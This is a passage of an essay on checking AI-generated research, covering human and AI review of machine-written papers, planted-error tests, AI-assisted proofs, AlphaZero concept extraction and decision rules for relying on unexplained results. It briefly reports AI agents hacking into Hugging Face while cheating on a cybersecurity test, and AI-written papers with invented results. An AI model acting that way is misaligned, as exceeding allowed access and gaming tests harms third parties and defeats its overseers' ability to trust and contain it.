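The largest human review of AI-written papers comes from the builders of an automated research system. *FARS* (2026) reports that the system wrote 166 machine learning papers, and that 55 volunteer experts wrote 282 reviews of 140 of them. The reviewers had access to the code, logs and raw data, and had to check the papers' claims against them. On a scale from 1 to 4, they gave the papers an average of 2.46 for presentation, 2.15 for soundness and 2.00 for contribution, so they rated the writing higher than the research.

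In 16.7% of the reviews, the reviewer formally reported a breach of research integrity, such as an invented result or a method that did not match the code. An AI model later analyzed the reviews and found that 44% described at least one problem of this general kind. The study cannot support the builders' conclusion that reviewers "reliably caught" the most serious failures, because nobody knows how many the reviewers missed. Planting a few errors in the papers would have given an estimate of that number.

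Reviewers reported breaches in 43.5% of the reviews that gave a paper the lowest rating, but in only 2.0% of those that gave the highest rating any paper received. This may be because dishonest papers earned low ratings, or because reviewers searched less hard once they liked a paper. In the second case, the most convincing papers received the weakest checks.

Audits of AI research are much more accurate when auditors can see records of how the work was done. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* reports a test on a balanced set of cases, some with natural failures by AI research systems and some with failures the testers induced. Audits of the manuscript alone were right 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance. With the records, accuracy rose to 81.5%.

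Reviewers often lack such records. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% had public code, but only 38% had logs of the runs or the random starting values needed to repeat them. A reviewer who has only the code can see what the system could have run, but can't tell which attempts it left out.

Most planted-error tests of AI reviewers have used human-written papers. The best system in Litvak's test found 71 of the 100 errors he planted. Together, the systems found 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions. For one of these, he deleted the authors' statement that they had reported every measure and exclusion, and no system flagged that it was missing. This weakness would matter in a safety report whose main fault was that it left out failures.

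Combining different AI reviewers helped in Litvak's test, but running the same model three times found no additional errors. Combining reviewers' votes may be less useful than combining their lists of errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites a study in which nine AI judges shared so many mistakes that their votes were worth about two independent ones.

Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. Three leading models given identical instructions differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they found. Two small models adapted for reviewing machine-learning papers found less than 3%. One of them was trained on about 79,000 human reviews, so extensive training on reviews does not ensure that a model can find errors.

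| Reviewers | Errors | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| *British Medical Journal* reviewers (*Keep calm and carry on*) | Major errors planted in medical papers | 29–33% |
| Best single AI system (Litvak) | 100 planted in psychology papers | 71% |
| All AI systems combined (Litvak) | The same 100 | 93% |
| Best AI system on astrophysics (Zubeldia and colleagues) | 177 planted | 71% |
| Best AI system on machine learning (Zubeldia and colleagues) | 180 planted | 81% |

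The papers and errors differed, so the table does not show that AI reviewers are two or three times as good as people. AI reviewers also raise false alarms. Zubeldia and colleagues reported a false-positive rate below 10% for most systems. Litvak did not measure this rate, and his best system made 512 comments on ten papers. Scientists who checked AI reviews for *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found that one reviewer had misquoted a paper and then criticised the misquotation. People who must sort through dozens of comments on each paper may stop checking them carefully.

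### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

The main objection to these tests is that people invent the planted errors, while an AI system may make mistakes that would not occur to a person. Suppose reviewers catch all 40 planted errors, but only 80 of 100 real errors resemble the planted ones. Reviewers may still miss up to about six of those 80. If they catch only 10% of the other 20, they miss 18 more, for a total of up to 24. Someone who applied the test result to all 100 errors would expect reviewers to miss no more than seven.

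In human-written papers, planted errors have been a tolerable guide to how well reviewers catch real ones. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers found only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies already present in a group of clinical trials. That is somewhat worse than the 29–33% for planted errors, although missing information may be harder to spot than a mistake. There is no similar comparison for AI-written research.

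One response is to have AI systems plant the errors, as Zubeldia and colleagues did. Bowkis and colleagues propose going further, with two opposing teams. A red team would instruct an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and a blue team would try to find them with help from other agents. The researchers would then record which kinds of error the blue team missed, how serious they were and which review process worked best. Using agents should produce errors that people would not invent. However, an agent can deliberately plant only errors it can recognise, and the most worrying mistakes are those it would judge correct.

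Testers can also match the planted errors to those that occur naturally. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI checker on 2,500 published AI papers and found an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, 54% of them in mathematics or formulas. But such a count leaves out errors the checker misses. Litvak considers correcting for this by assuming that if reviewers catch only 10% of one type of error, the true number is ten times what they find. He points out that the correction fails for any type that nobody catches.

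Two reviewers working separately can provide an estimate of how many errors they both missed, without any planted errors. Suppose the first finds 20 errors in a set of AI papers and the second finds 15, 10 of which the first also found. The second reviewer caught half of the errors the first found, so the 15 are probably about half of the total, which would be 30. Together they found 25, so they missed about five. If both reviewers tend to miss the same kinds of errors, though, the true number will be higher.

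The most convincing evidence would come from choosing accepted results at random and checking them far more thoroughly, for example by repeating the research from scratch. If 50 such checks found no errors, we could be 95% confident that at most about 6% of accepted results are wrong. This method measures the AI system's own errors, including kinds nobody thought to plant. But it works only where a deeper check can show whether a result is correct, which may not be possible for a claim that the next system is safe.

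Reviewers may not even agree with one another about such claims. When Artiles and colleagues asked people with graduate degrees which of two AI-written research reports was better, pairs of participants agreed 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Planting a wrong number in those reports would show whether the reviewers read carefully but not whether they could judge the research.

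### Signs that review has become a formality

A low rejection rate could mean that reviewers have stopped checking or that the research is good. It becomes worrying if reviewers also approve papers altered to contain errors, or if nobody has tested whether they would.

Other signs appear in how reviewers work. They may spend the same few minutes on each paper even as the papers grow longer and more complex. Gusev and Bernal Neira found that their agents could write more notes in a day than the two researchers could read in a week, and a reviewer with a deadline will be tempted to skim. Access records may show that reviewers approved a result without opening its code or logs. Reviewers may also comment mostly on wording and never ask which experiments failed or what the report leaves out.

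Reviewers may also be passing on an AI system's opinion as their own. In the *FARS* study, reviewers used a language model for 74.5% of the reviews. Most reviewers said they used it to polish and summarise, which is harmless if they had already reached their own view. A developer can have reviewers record a verdict and their main doubts before they see any AI assessment. If their verdicts then nearly always move towards the AI system's, even when it is wrong, the reviewers are adding little to the AI assessment.

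Review can also become a formality when the reviewers are competent but their verdict changes nothing, for example because the developer has already started using the result. Planted errors can reveal this too, if the testers track what happens after a reviewer objects.

The clearest sign that human review has stopped catching errors is that reviewers approve papers altered to contain errors at the same rate as unaltered papers. If 100 of 1,000 results are wrong before such a review, about 10% of the approved results will still be wrong after it.

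## Turning a verified result into something people understand

People understand a result when they can explain why it holds and use its ideas on new problems. A successful check doesn't necessarily enable them to do either. In the autumn of 2026, mathematicians had machine-made proofs that they had good reason to believe but could not explain.

Levent Alpöge could not fully explain the Riemann proof he produced with Claude. He admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. His account of those parts drew on a machine-written summary and, he warned, "might make zero sense". He referred doubters to the Lean code, which is good evidence that the theorem is true but doesn't help much in understanding why. In Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, he concedes that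 the code is "full of garbage obviously, but compiles". He also explains that the 250,000-page written version, which several news reports had taken literally, was a joke.

### How much of the Riemann proof people can explain

People can already explain the outline. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov proved a similar statement in a simpler setting that mirrors the whole numbers. He used a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers themselves. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* divides the resulting argument into three steps:

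1. An estimate shows that certain weighted sums over the primes never exceed their expected value by much more than √x, throughout long stretches of x that start as late as one likes.
2. A zero to the right of the line in the hypothesis would break this limit. If its real part were 0.6, for example, the sums would stray by about x^0.6. When x is 10²⁰, that is a hundred times √x.
3. The zeros are symmetric about the line, so if there are none to the right, there are none to the left.

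Number theorists know the methods of steps 2 and 3 well, and almost all the difficulty is in step 1. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes one of the central ideas of step 1, constructing objects that are highly divisible but limited in size. In an elementary version of the idea, a whole number divisible by 1,000 and smaller than 1,000 can only be 0. A reader who understands this knows what kind of argument to look for in step 1 but is still far from able to check it.

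Several people are trying to fill in the rest. Rubinstein's guide works through the simplest case in full and lists what remains to be written, but it doesn't yet explain the hard inequality of step 1. Root.cz reports two longer accounts, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, which link the argument to the checked code. AI systems did much of the work on both, and nobody has yet completed an independent human review of either.

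The shortened Lean proof also has a readable edition, which is about four times as long as the compact one. So a shorter proof is not always easier to follow, presumably because readers need intermediate statements and explanations that Lean's kernel does not require.

Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, has had a similar experience with the proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture that OpenAI released in October. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times report, reports that the result spared him several technical difficulties in his own work. But he doubted that anyone understood the proof, which had not yet been verified. He could use the conclusion without understanding the reasoning, but his own results would then depend on an unverified proof.

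The outcome was better for an AI result of May 2026 on the unit-distance problem. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can have at most five such pairs, as in two equilateral triangles that share a side. Mathematicians rewrote the AI system's argument in readable form, so other specialists could study the ideas directly. Rubinstein's readers still have to rely on a machine for the hardest part of the Riemann proof. The unit-distance case shows that people can make an AI-generated proof readable, but it is a weak guide to how long it will take to rewrite one that draws on so many branches of number theory.

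### Drawing new concepts from AlphaZero

Mathematicians at least have a written proof, but a chess program produces only moves, and the knowledge behind them is spread across a neural network. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, learned chess by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues tried to extract some of its knowledge.

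AlphaZero converts each chess position into a long list of numbers, *z*, before it chooses a move. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as a direction in the space of these lists. The direction is another list, *v*, and the dot product *v · z* measures how strongly a position shows the concept.

To find concepts that matter for planning, they compared lines of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it considered and rejected. In outline, they looked for a list *v* that makes

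|v₁| + |v₂| + |v₃| + …

as small as possible while keeping *v · z⁺* above *v · z⁻* for every pair, where *z⁺* comes from the preferred line and *z⁻* from the rejected one. Keeping the sum small pushes most entries of *v* to zero, so the concept depends on few of the network's numbers.

As an invented example, suppose each position has only three numbers. In one pair, the preferred position is (3, 5, 1) and the rejected one is (3, 2, 4). In a second pair, the preferred position is (7, 6, 2) and the rejected one is (8, 1, 2). Only the second number is higher in the preferred position both times, so the direction (0, 1, 0) separates the pairs. The researchers do not yet know what the second number means in chess, only that AlphaZero favours lines that raise it.

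Many such directions will be useless to people, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways. One was to test whether a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn the concept. They trained it to imitate the strong version's choices in positions that showed the concept strongly. They kept the concept only if this training improved the weaker version's choices in other positions showing the same concept more than training on unrelated positions did.

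They also checked whether the concept was new to people. They ran human games and AlphaZero's games through the network and extracted the main patterns in each set of results. If the patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct *v* more accurately than the same number of patterns from human games, they counted the concept as new.

Four leading grandmasters then tried to learn the concepts that remained. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's lines for them, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts in words. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set. According to 72news.ru, which summarises an excerpt from Grace Huckins's book *The Prediction Revolution*, their comments suggested that they had partly understood the purpose of AlphaZero's moves.

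The result is encouraging but slight. If each player had been equally likely to improve or decline, all four would still have improved one time in 16. No comparison group practised without AlphaZero's lines, so familiarity with the puzzles may explain part of the gain. The study counted AlphaZero's choice as the correct answer to each puzzle, so it measured whether players came to agree with the program, not whether they won more games.

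The filters also limit the conclusion because they were designed to discard any concept that a weaker network could not learn from examples. The discarded concepts probably include the ones people would find hardest. The study therefore shows that experts can learn some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar knowledge, but not that they can learn most of it. Been Kim acknowledges that chess puzzles have no obvious equivalent in science, and that a scientist would hardly be satisfied solving problems with a method they could not explain to colleagues.

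### What Go players learned from programs

Go provides evidence on a much larger scale, because professionals began studying with strong programs soon after AlphaGo's matches. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate how much each move raised or lowered the player's chance of winning, compared with the move the program would have chosen.

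Human play improved markedly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also more often chose moves that nobody had recorded before in the same situation, and those new moves became associated with better decisions. The timing is consistent with players having learned from the programs, though this kind of study cannot rule out other causes.

How much players understood is less clear. A professional who memorised a program's opening at home would appear in the data as someone playing a new and better move. A Go program also judged the moves, so a player who copied another program's habits would tend to score well. Players who studied with KataGo for years learned a good deal about how to play but very little about when the program could be wrong, and they did not discover that it could lose a large ring of stones.

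### Tools for larger bodies of research

Schut and colleagues needed a specialised study to teach four people a few concepts. If AI systems produce research in bulk, people will need faster ways to understand it.

One approach is to make the discovery system work in a form that people can read. Krenn and Champion describe an algorithm called Theseus, which represents a quantum-optics experiment as a graph, a set of points joined by lines, and removes whatever the result does not need. Krenn's earlier computer-designed experiments usually took weeks to understand, but with Theseus his group could often see immediately why a design worked. When Theseus found a way to produce a certain kind of entanglement between two-level particles, the group recognised the structure and extended it to particles with more levels. The approach depends on a compact notation that people can read and that fits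 the problem, which may explain why Krenn's group could not repeat the success with the gravitational-wave detectors.

Krenn also hopes that tools, possibly neural networks themselves, will break incomprehensible solutions into pieces that people can manage. The long AI-assisted accounts of the Riemann proof are an early attempt at this. They are easy to produce, and if they come with an AI system, it can answer readers' questions. But a thousand pages of explanation can themselves be hard to check.

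Condensing a large body of research into a few new papers, as Bowkis and colleagues suggest, would give people less to read. But an agent might be able to predict the original conclusions from condensed papers that people can't understand, so a developer that wants people to understand the research would have to test the papers on people. It could hold back 40 results and ask two groups of specialists to predict them, one that had read only the condensed papers and one that had read only the original titles. If both groups did equally well, the condensed papers would have taught the first group nothing useful about those results.

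Carter proposes a permanent "translation layer" between AI science and human science. He wants systems built to explain findings rather than make them, and public collections where researchers can question AI-generated results, much as they now use preprint servers or the protein database UniProt. He also wants researchers to track how AI systems' concepts drift away from human ones.

This would address his worry that good discoveries will go unused, but it could make an old problem worse. Scientists who know a field only through one translator have no independent way to notice the translator's mistakes. Two translators that different groups built from different data would be safer, because disagreements between their accounts would at least show people where to look for mistakes.

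### How to tell whether an explanation is true

A correct result can come with a false explanation. A schoolchild who "cancels the sixes" in 16/64 gets 1/4, which is right, and the same trick works on 26/65 and 19/95. But cancelling the threes in 13/34 also gives 1/4, and the true value is about 0.38. A reader who checked only the first three answers would have accepted a rule that is almost always wrong.

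With AI research, a reader should first check that the explanation describes the result that was verified. Mathematicians spent weeks trying to follow OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper before Anders Hansen's team found that it did not match the Lean code. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, a reader who understood the paper would still not have learned why the verified proof works.

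Krenn and Champion take a more general test from the philosopher Henk de Regt. On his account, a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing the exact calculation. Someone who understands why a detector design is sensitive should be able to predict roughly what happens if a mirror moves or the laser becomes stronger, before running the simulation. The prediction has to be about a case that person has not seen, since almost any story can be fitted to known results.

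An explanation should also fail where the result fails. Fermat's Last Theorem does not hold for squares, because 3² + 4² = 5², so any account of the theorem that works equally well for squares must be wrong. In 1936 Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described functions that share the zeta function's symmetry but have zeros off the critical line. An explanation of the Riemann hypothesis that relied on that symmetry alone would apply to those functions too, so it can't be right. For an experimental method, researchers can remove the part that supposedly makes it work and see whether the score drops.

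Been Kim and colleagues applied this reasoning to software that highlights which parts of a picture led a neural network to its answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), they replaced the network's learned settings with random ones, which should have completely changed any accurate account of the network's reasoning. With some popular methods, the highlighting hardly changed, so it could not have been showing what the network had learned. People had found the highlighting convincing because it outlined the objects that a person would look at.

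Krenn and Champion have turned de Regt's criterion into a harder test, in which the explainer has to teach what they understand to someone else. If the student can then solve new problems, the explanation conveyed something usable. Krenn and Champion concede that the test does not scale, because it takes people's time. A student who learned a trick that happens to work, such as cancelling the sixes, could also pass if the problems were badly chosen.

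This list leaves out readers' sense that they have understood, because fluent writing can give them that feeling even when they haven't, and AI systems now write fluently about almost anything. The feeling may still prompt readers to try making a prediction.

### Results that may have no short explanation

Some verified results may have no short proof. Suppose that every provable statement had a proof shorter than some limit that a computer could calculate from the statement's length. A program could then decide whether any given statement was provable by trying every possible proof up to that limit. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing's work of 1936 implies that no program can do this for all of ordinary mathematics. So for any such limit, however large, some theorems have no proof below it.

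The argument does not show which theorems these are, and they may not include any that people care about. A 2016 result by Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek may well be an example of a fact without a short reason. They proved that the whole numbers up to 7,824 can be coloured red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² are all the same colour, but that this is impossible for the numbers up to 7,825. Their proof took up about 200 terabytes. Anyone can understand how the computer searched the cases, but there may be no better reason for the limit than that every case failed.

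Experimental results can also be hard to explain because they depend on many small factors. If 1,000 factors contribute equally and independently to the variation in an outcome, an explanation that names ten of them accounts for only 1% of that variation. An AI system could still predict the outcome well by tracking all 1,000. A person could understand how the system makes its predictions but still have no short explanation for any particular prediction.

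It is hard to know when to stop looking for a shorter proof. The original Riemann proof might have seemed irreducibly long until the team at Anthropic shortened it. Readers can also settle for knowing the plan of a proof, as they did with the four-colour theorem. Knowing the plan is much better than nothing, because it lets them see what the conclusion depends on.

### Whether understanding matters once a result is verified

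On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published an open letter arguing that AI companies' goals and those of mathematicians are "severely misaligned". The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* quotes them describing solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for insight. According to ABC Color's *Élite matemática mundial alerta choque entre la IA y los objetivos* (2026), they object that companies have turned famous problems into a contest. Claims then arrive faster than people can check them, identify what is new and connect them with earlier work. The medallists do not reject AI itself. More than 7,000 people signed the letter within a week.

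Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that these objections "will not age well". In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but calls understanding, in some sense, "a luxury". Mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not fully understood, and no one person can absorb the whole classification of finite simple groups. He sees building on machine-checked proofs as an extension of this practice.

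The two sides are partly answering different questions, because people want understanding for at least three reasons.

Understanding a formal proof adds little protection against error when experts have examined the statement in advance, as with the Riemann hypothesis. Nguyen's argument is strongest there. It is weaker when the definitions are new, because people must understand them to tell whether the theorem is the one they wanted. It is weaker still for a method that has only passed tests, because understanding the method can show in advance where it will fail, as it could have for one of the methods in Anthropic's April study.

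The classification of finite simple groups is also an imperfect precedent, because people wrote its original parts and could answer questions about them. Seo In-suk, a mathematician at Seoul National University, argues in Korea JoongAng Daily's *15-year-old claims AI helped crack 300-year-old math puzzle* that an author must understand every aspect of a paper and be able to answer questions about it. The article is about Jung Gi-hyo, a ninth grader who used Claude to show that a certain solid cannot pass through a hole in a copy of itself. He says he cannot verify every detail, but trusts the conclusion because another paper reached it by a different route. That is a reasonable ground for belief, but readers have nobody to question about his own proof. Alpöge would not meet Seo's standard either, yet his theorem is among the most thoroughly checked in history. The standard is therefore sensible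 for papers that rely on trust in their authors, but much less so for results that others can check without the authors' help.

People also want to understand results so they can use them in new work. Dongryul Kim's use of the Hodge result suggests that people can apply mathematics without knowing why it works, although a mathematician writing in Nautilus claims that nobody can. Applying a theorem requires only that its conditions hold. Understanding matters more when the conditions do not quite hold and someone has to adapt the argument, as Krenn's group did with Theseus.

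In March, Terence Tao told an interviewer that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because a solution should require new mathematics or a new connection between fields, according to Understanding AI. In an October lecture covered by The Indian Express, he compared open problems to "lighthouses" that guide exploration. Failed attempts can teach more than the solution, and if the solution comes too early, nobody may explore the other routes. He now wants the profession to reward the *digestion* of proofs, by which he means absorbing them, simplifying them and putting them in context.

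Go players tried more new moves after the programs arrived, which is modest evidence against the fear that machines' answers stifle exploration. But a Go player can try out an idea and benefit from it in the next game. A young mathematician may find little reason to spend years on other approaches to a solved problem if journals and employers reward only the first solution. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher who also responded to the letter, blames mathematicians for this more than the companies. He points out that mathematicians' own institutions have long counted papers, and that machines are now very good at producing them.

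AI systems may also take over some of the new work. On 29 November the AI company Axiom announced that it had extended Alpöge's method to a wider family of functions, according to Root.cz. The extension assumes three results without proving them in Lean, and someone still has to confirm that these match the published theorems. If the extension is correct, it will show that others can build on the method quickly, but not that people understood it, because a machine can extend an argument too.

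Finally, many scientists value understanding for itself. Krenn and Champion imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of every experiment, and say that scientists would still want to know how. Krenn expects physics to produce solutions that physicists cannot understand, and finds this unacceptable because, to him, understanding is the whole point of physics. Ana Caraiani, a mathematician at Imperial College London, considers the Riemann proof largely a victory for human mathematics, since it rests on structures that people built. But she says that, besides proving results, mathematics was always about building those structures and understanding them, as a way to understand the universe.

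No experiment can refute this view, but a patient who needs a drug may reasonably disagree. Nguyen is closer to this view than the word "luxury" suggests, because he expects whole communities of mathematicians to work on interpreting what AI systems produce. The economist Filipe Campante likewise predicts that experts who can follow AI results will become more valuable as those results become harder to judge. His evidence is indirect and comes from an experiment with a German newspaper, in which readers who had struggled to tell AI-generated pictures from real ones trusted the paper less but visited it more.

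It is unclear whether enough people will do the interpreting. The manuscripts that OpenAI released in October fall into 372 families of related results. If one specialist needed three months to digest each family, an invented but reasonable figure, the collection would take 93 years of full-time work. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, objects to leaving researchers to do this kind of work unpaid. Someone will have to pay for it or choose which results are worth understanding.

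## Deciding how far to rely on a result

People who must act on a result before it is fully explained rarely have to accept or reject it outright. They can report it as a claim, try it where a mistake would do little harm, build other work on it, or take an irreversible step based on it. Each of these uses requires stronger evidence than the one before.

Let *p* be the chance that the result is wrong for the intended use, *B* the benefit of using it if it is right, and *L* the loss if it is wrong. Using the result beats ignoring it when

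(1 − p) · B > p · L, which is the same as p < B / (B + L).

If a mistake would do as much harm as a success would do good, the result only has to be more likely right than wrong. If the harm would be 1,000 times as large as the benefit, *p*, the probability that the result is wrong, has to be below about 0.1%. Good checks give people grounds for believing that *p* is low. Being able to reverse a decision to use the result lowers *L*, the loss from a mistake, because the loss stops growing once somebody notices the mistake and reverses the decision.

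Most of these quantities are hard to estimate, but rough values are often enough to find the right cell in this table.

| Strongest evidence so far | Mistakes are cheap and easy to undo | Mistakes are expensive but reversible | Mistakes are irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several independent kernels accept the proof, and experts have confirmed the statement | Use it | Use it, and record what depends on it | Use it as mathematics, and test separately whether its assumptions hold in the real world |
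| It passed held-out tests under the conditions of use | Use it | Introduce it in stages and keep the old method ready | Use it only if the tests could have revealed rare failures and something else limits the harm |
| It passed tests under different conditions, or reviewers with a known catch rate approved it | Try it | Run a small trial first | Wait |
| Reviewers approved it, but nobody has measured what they miss | Try it, and watch for errors | Get another check first | Wait |
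| Only the author has checked it | Treat it as a lead | Wait | Wait |

### Three decisions

Suppose a number theorist wants to cite Alpöge's theorem in a new proof. If the new proof needs only what the formal statement covers, the evidence belongs in the top row. If the theorem failed, the number theorist and anyone who had built on the new proof would have to correct their papers. Mathematicians know how to limit that damage. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, they had already proved a large body of results on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis was true. A paper that names the theorem wherever it relies on it could be made conditional on the hypothesis with a few small edits. So the number theorist can cite the theorem now. The withheld Yang–Mills proof belongs in the bottom row, and a careful author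 would mention it only as a claim.

Suppose a developer is considering one of the training methods from Anthropic's August study for its main model. The method did well on a secret benchmark and on somewhat larger models, but the developer's model is much larger still, and the study could have missed a fall in capability of ten points or more. That puts the method in the third row. To use invented numbers, say the method has a 30% chance of disappointing, success is worth 10, and going back to the old model loses 5. A trial then has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5. If the developer instead releases the model at once and customers build products on it, a failure might lose 50, and the expected value falls to −8, even though the evidence about the method is the same. The developer should run the trial, decide beforehand what result would end it, and avoid training other models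 on the new model's output, because a flaw could then remain in those models after the method is dropped.

The third decision is whether to deploy a system based on an AI-written safety assessment. Suppose the assessment puts the chance of danger at 1 in 4,000, and the developer judges that a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as the release would be good, so the risk is well below the 0.1% limit. A 10% chance that all the papers behind the assessment share a false assumption would raise the risk to about 2.5%, as in the earlier example, or 25 times the limit. The developer needs evidence that does not depend on that assumption. Until it has some, the table allows only uses that people can reverse, such as research on an isolated network.

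People also need to check whether a use of a result can be reversed. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that the company should not rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models.

### Prize rules and journal rules

A result can be ready for one use but not another. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. International Business Times reports that the institute considers awarding the prize only if a qualifying outlet published the solution at least two years ago and mathematicians generally accept it. Alpöge released code and a four-page note on his website, so the two-year wait has probably not begun.

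The two-year wait suits a prize because a prize is awkward to take back and only the winner needs it soon. Meanwhile, other mathematicians can use the theorem, and their work may expose an error that referees missed. A similar rule would be much less suitable for a safety decision, because if the experts were wrong, the system could cause harm during the two years it was running.

A committee of five physicists decides what happens next with the Yang–Mills proof and, according to Hindustan Times, "would like to be convinced that it is correct" before releasing it. Waiting spares readers a proof that may be wrong, but it also keeps the proof from most of the people who might find an error.

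Journals mainly regulate disclosure. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) explains that many require authors to disclose relevant AI use and do not recognise AI tools as authors, so a person remains accountable. Readers learn from a disclosure that AI was involved, but not how anyone examined its contribution. For example, in *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*, Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026) disclose that they used several AI tools to write code and text and to interpret results, and they take complete responsibility. A reader who doubts an interpretation cannot tell from this disclosure whether a person or an AI tool proposed it.

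### Four decisions that stay with a person

A fuller record comes from Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*. They point out that an AI system's statistical script or simulation, like its formal statements, may not express the claim the researcher meant. In their framework, a person therefore decides at four fixed points:

1. Before the run, the person states the claims, the conditions for accepting them and any reading of an ambiguous phrase that matters.
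2. After the tools have run, the person reviews how the AI system read each claim, with the help of a literal translation of the code back into ordinary sentences.
3. After an audit has compared the code with the claims, the person decides whether to retry, accept a mismatch with a label, openly change the claim, or stop.
4. At the end, the person accepts or rejects the verdicts and decides what to change in the paper.

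Between these points the system can run unattended. Published default rules settle minor ambiguities before any tool runs, so the AI system cannot pick whichever reading is easiest to confirm. If one reading could be true and another false, the system tests both. Eigner and colleagues tried this on the claim that the largest value of x·e⁻ˣ, for x of at least 0, is 0.37. The maximum is 1/e, or 0.36788…, so the claim is false if 0.37 is exact and true if it is rounded. Two of the three tools settled both readings, but only the claim's author can know which one they meant.

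The framework also records who decided what. It counts how often the person or the AI system changed the other's next technical step, the scope of the work or the conditions for acceptance, and it quotes the person word for word. It gives no overall percentage for the AI system's share, because accepting a conclusion and writing thousands of lines of code can't be measured in the same unit.

This is a sensible design, but nobody has shown that it catches errors. Eigner and colleagues did not run the audit or compile the record for their example. The same AI system also wrote the code for all three tools, so it could misread a claim the same way all three times, and the claim would then appear to have no problems.

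Medvedev and colleagues measured how much a person has to read. They gave two AI agents four small scientific problems, such as predicting how coffee cools. The agents proposed assumptions, a scientist approved or rejected them, and Lean checked the reasoning. The scientist had to read between 16 and 97 lines of code for each answer, about an eighth of the total across the eight runs. But the number of lines is a poor measure of effort, because some one-line assumptions are much harder to judge than others. A scientist can easily judge an assumption about how a cup loses heat, while a whole field may be unable to settle whether small deceptive models behave like large ones.

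### Verification debt and a shared record of checks

An unchecked idea does no harm as long as everyone treats it as provisional. Celik and Al-Hashimi use the term *verification debt* for the checks still outstanding once people have begun to rely on an idea, for instance by designing an experiment around it. They suggest that research teams keep a map of their claims, assumptions, sources and tests, showing where each came from and who has checked it. At each *decision gate*, an accountable person must either have the outstanding checks done or accept on the record that they haven't been. If a test later refutes an assumption, the map shows which conclusions to reopen.

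Someone has to keep the map up to date. AI systems could draft it, but experts would then have to check the map as well as the research. Celik and Al-Hashimi want studies to measure that burden, and they accept that trying to verify everything would halt science.

There are too few reviewers to check even the unchecked results that matter. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (Zong and Zhang, 2026) reports that submissions to the main track of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. More than 20,000 people reviewed the 2025 papers. If each paper needs four reviews, each reviewer has to write about four for this conference alone.

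Much of the checking that people already do is also wasted because nobody else hears about it, as when a researcher tests a lemma before using it or runs a paper's code. Zong and Zhang propose a shared record that attaches each check to a specific claim and version, and grades its depth from 0 to 7. Level 2 is a check of one component, such as a step in a proof. Level 4 means running the supplied code, level 5 recreating the results, and level 6 testing the finding on new evidence. The grades should stop a hundred quick endorsements from outweighing one detailed audit. Contributors would also enter their verdicts before seeing anyone else's.

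Existing open-review sites mostly record whatever volunteers choose to read. Zong and Zhang want to direct people to neglected claims, with a priority score proportional to

fit × uncertainty × value × neglectedness × independence × gain / expected cost.

Here fit is the reviewer's competence for the task, and gain is how much a check of that depth would add. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer is equally suited to two tasks and equally independent of both. The first is to check an unchecked lemma that many papers use, with uncertainty 0.5, value 8, neglectedness 1 and gain 0.6. It would take 20 hours and scores 0.12. The second is to check a famous proof again, with uncertainty 0.02, value 10, neglectedness 0.1 and gain 0.1. It would take two hours and scores 0.001. The lemma scores 120 times higher, even though checking it takes ten times as long.

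If a whole field wrongly regards a claim as settled, the formula will give that claim almost no priority, however much depends on it, because its uncertainty score will be close to zero. Setting aside some reviewing time for claims chosen at random would reduce the risk of missing such errors.

A public record could also attract many poor AI-written papers from people who want their work to look scrutinized. Zong and Zhang would therefore accept papers without promising expert review, and would label those that no qualified person had evaluated.

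### Safety cases before training continues

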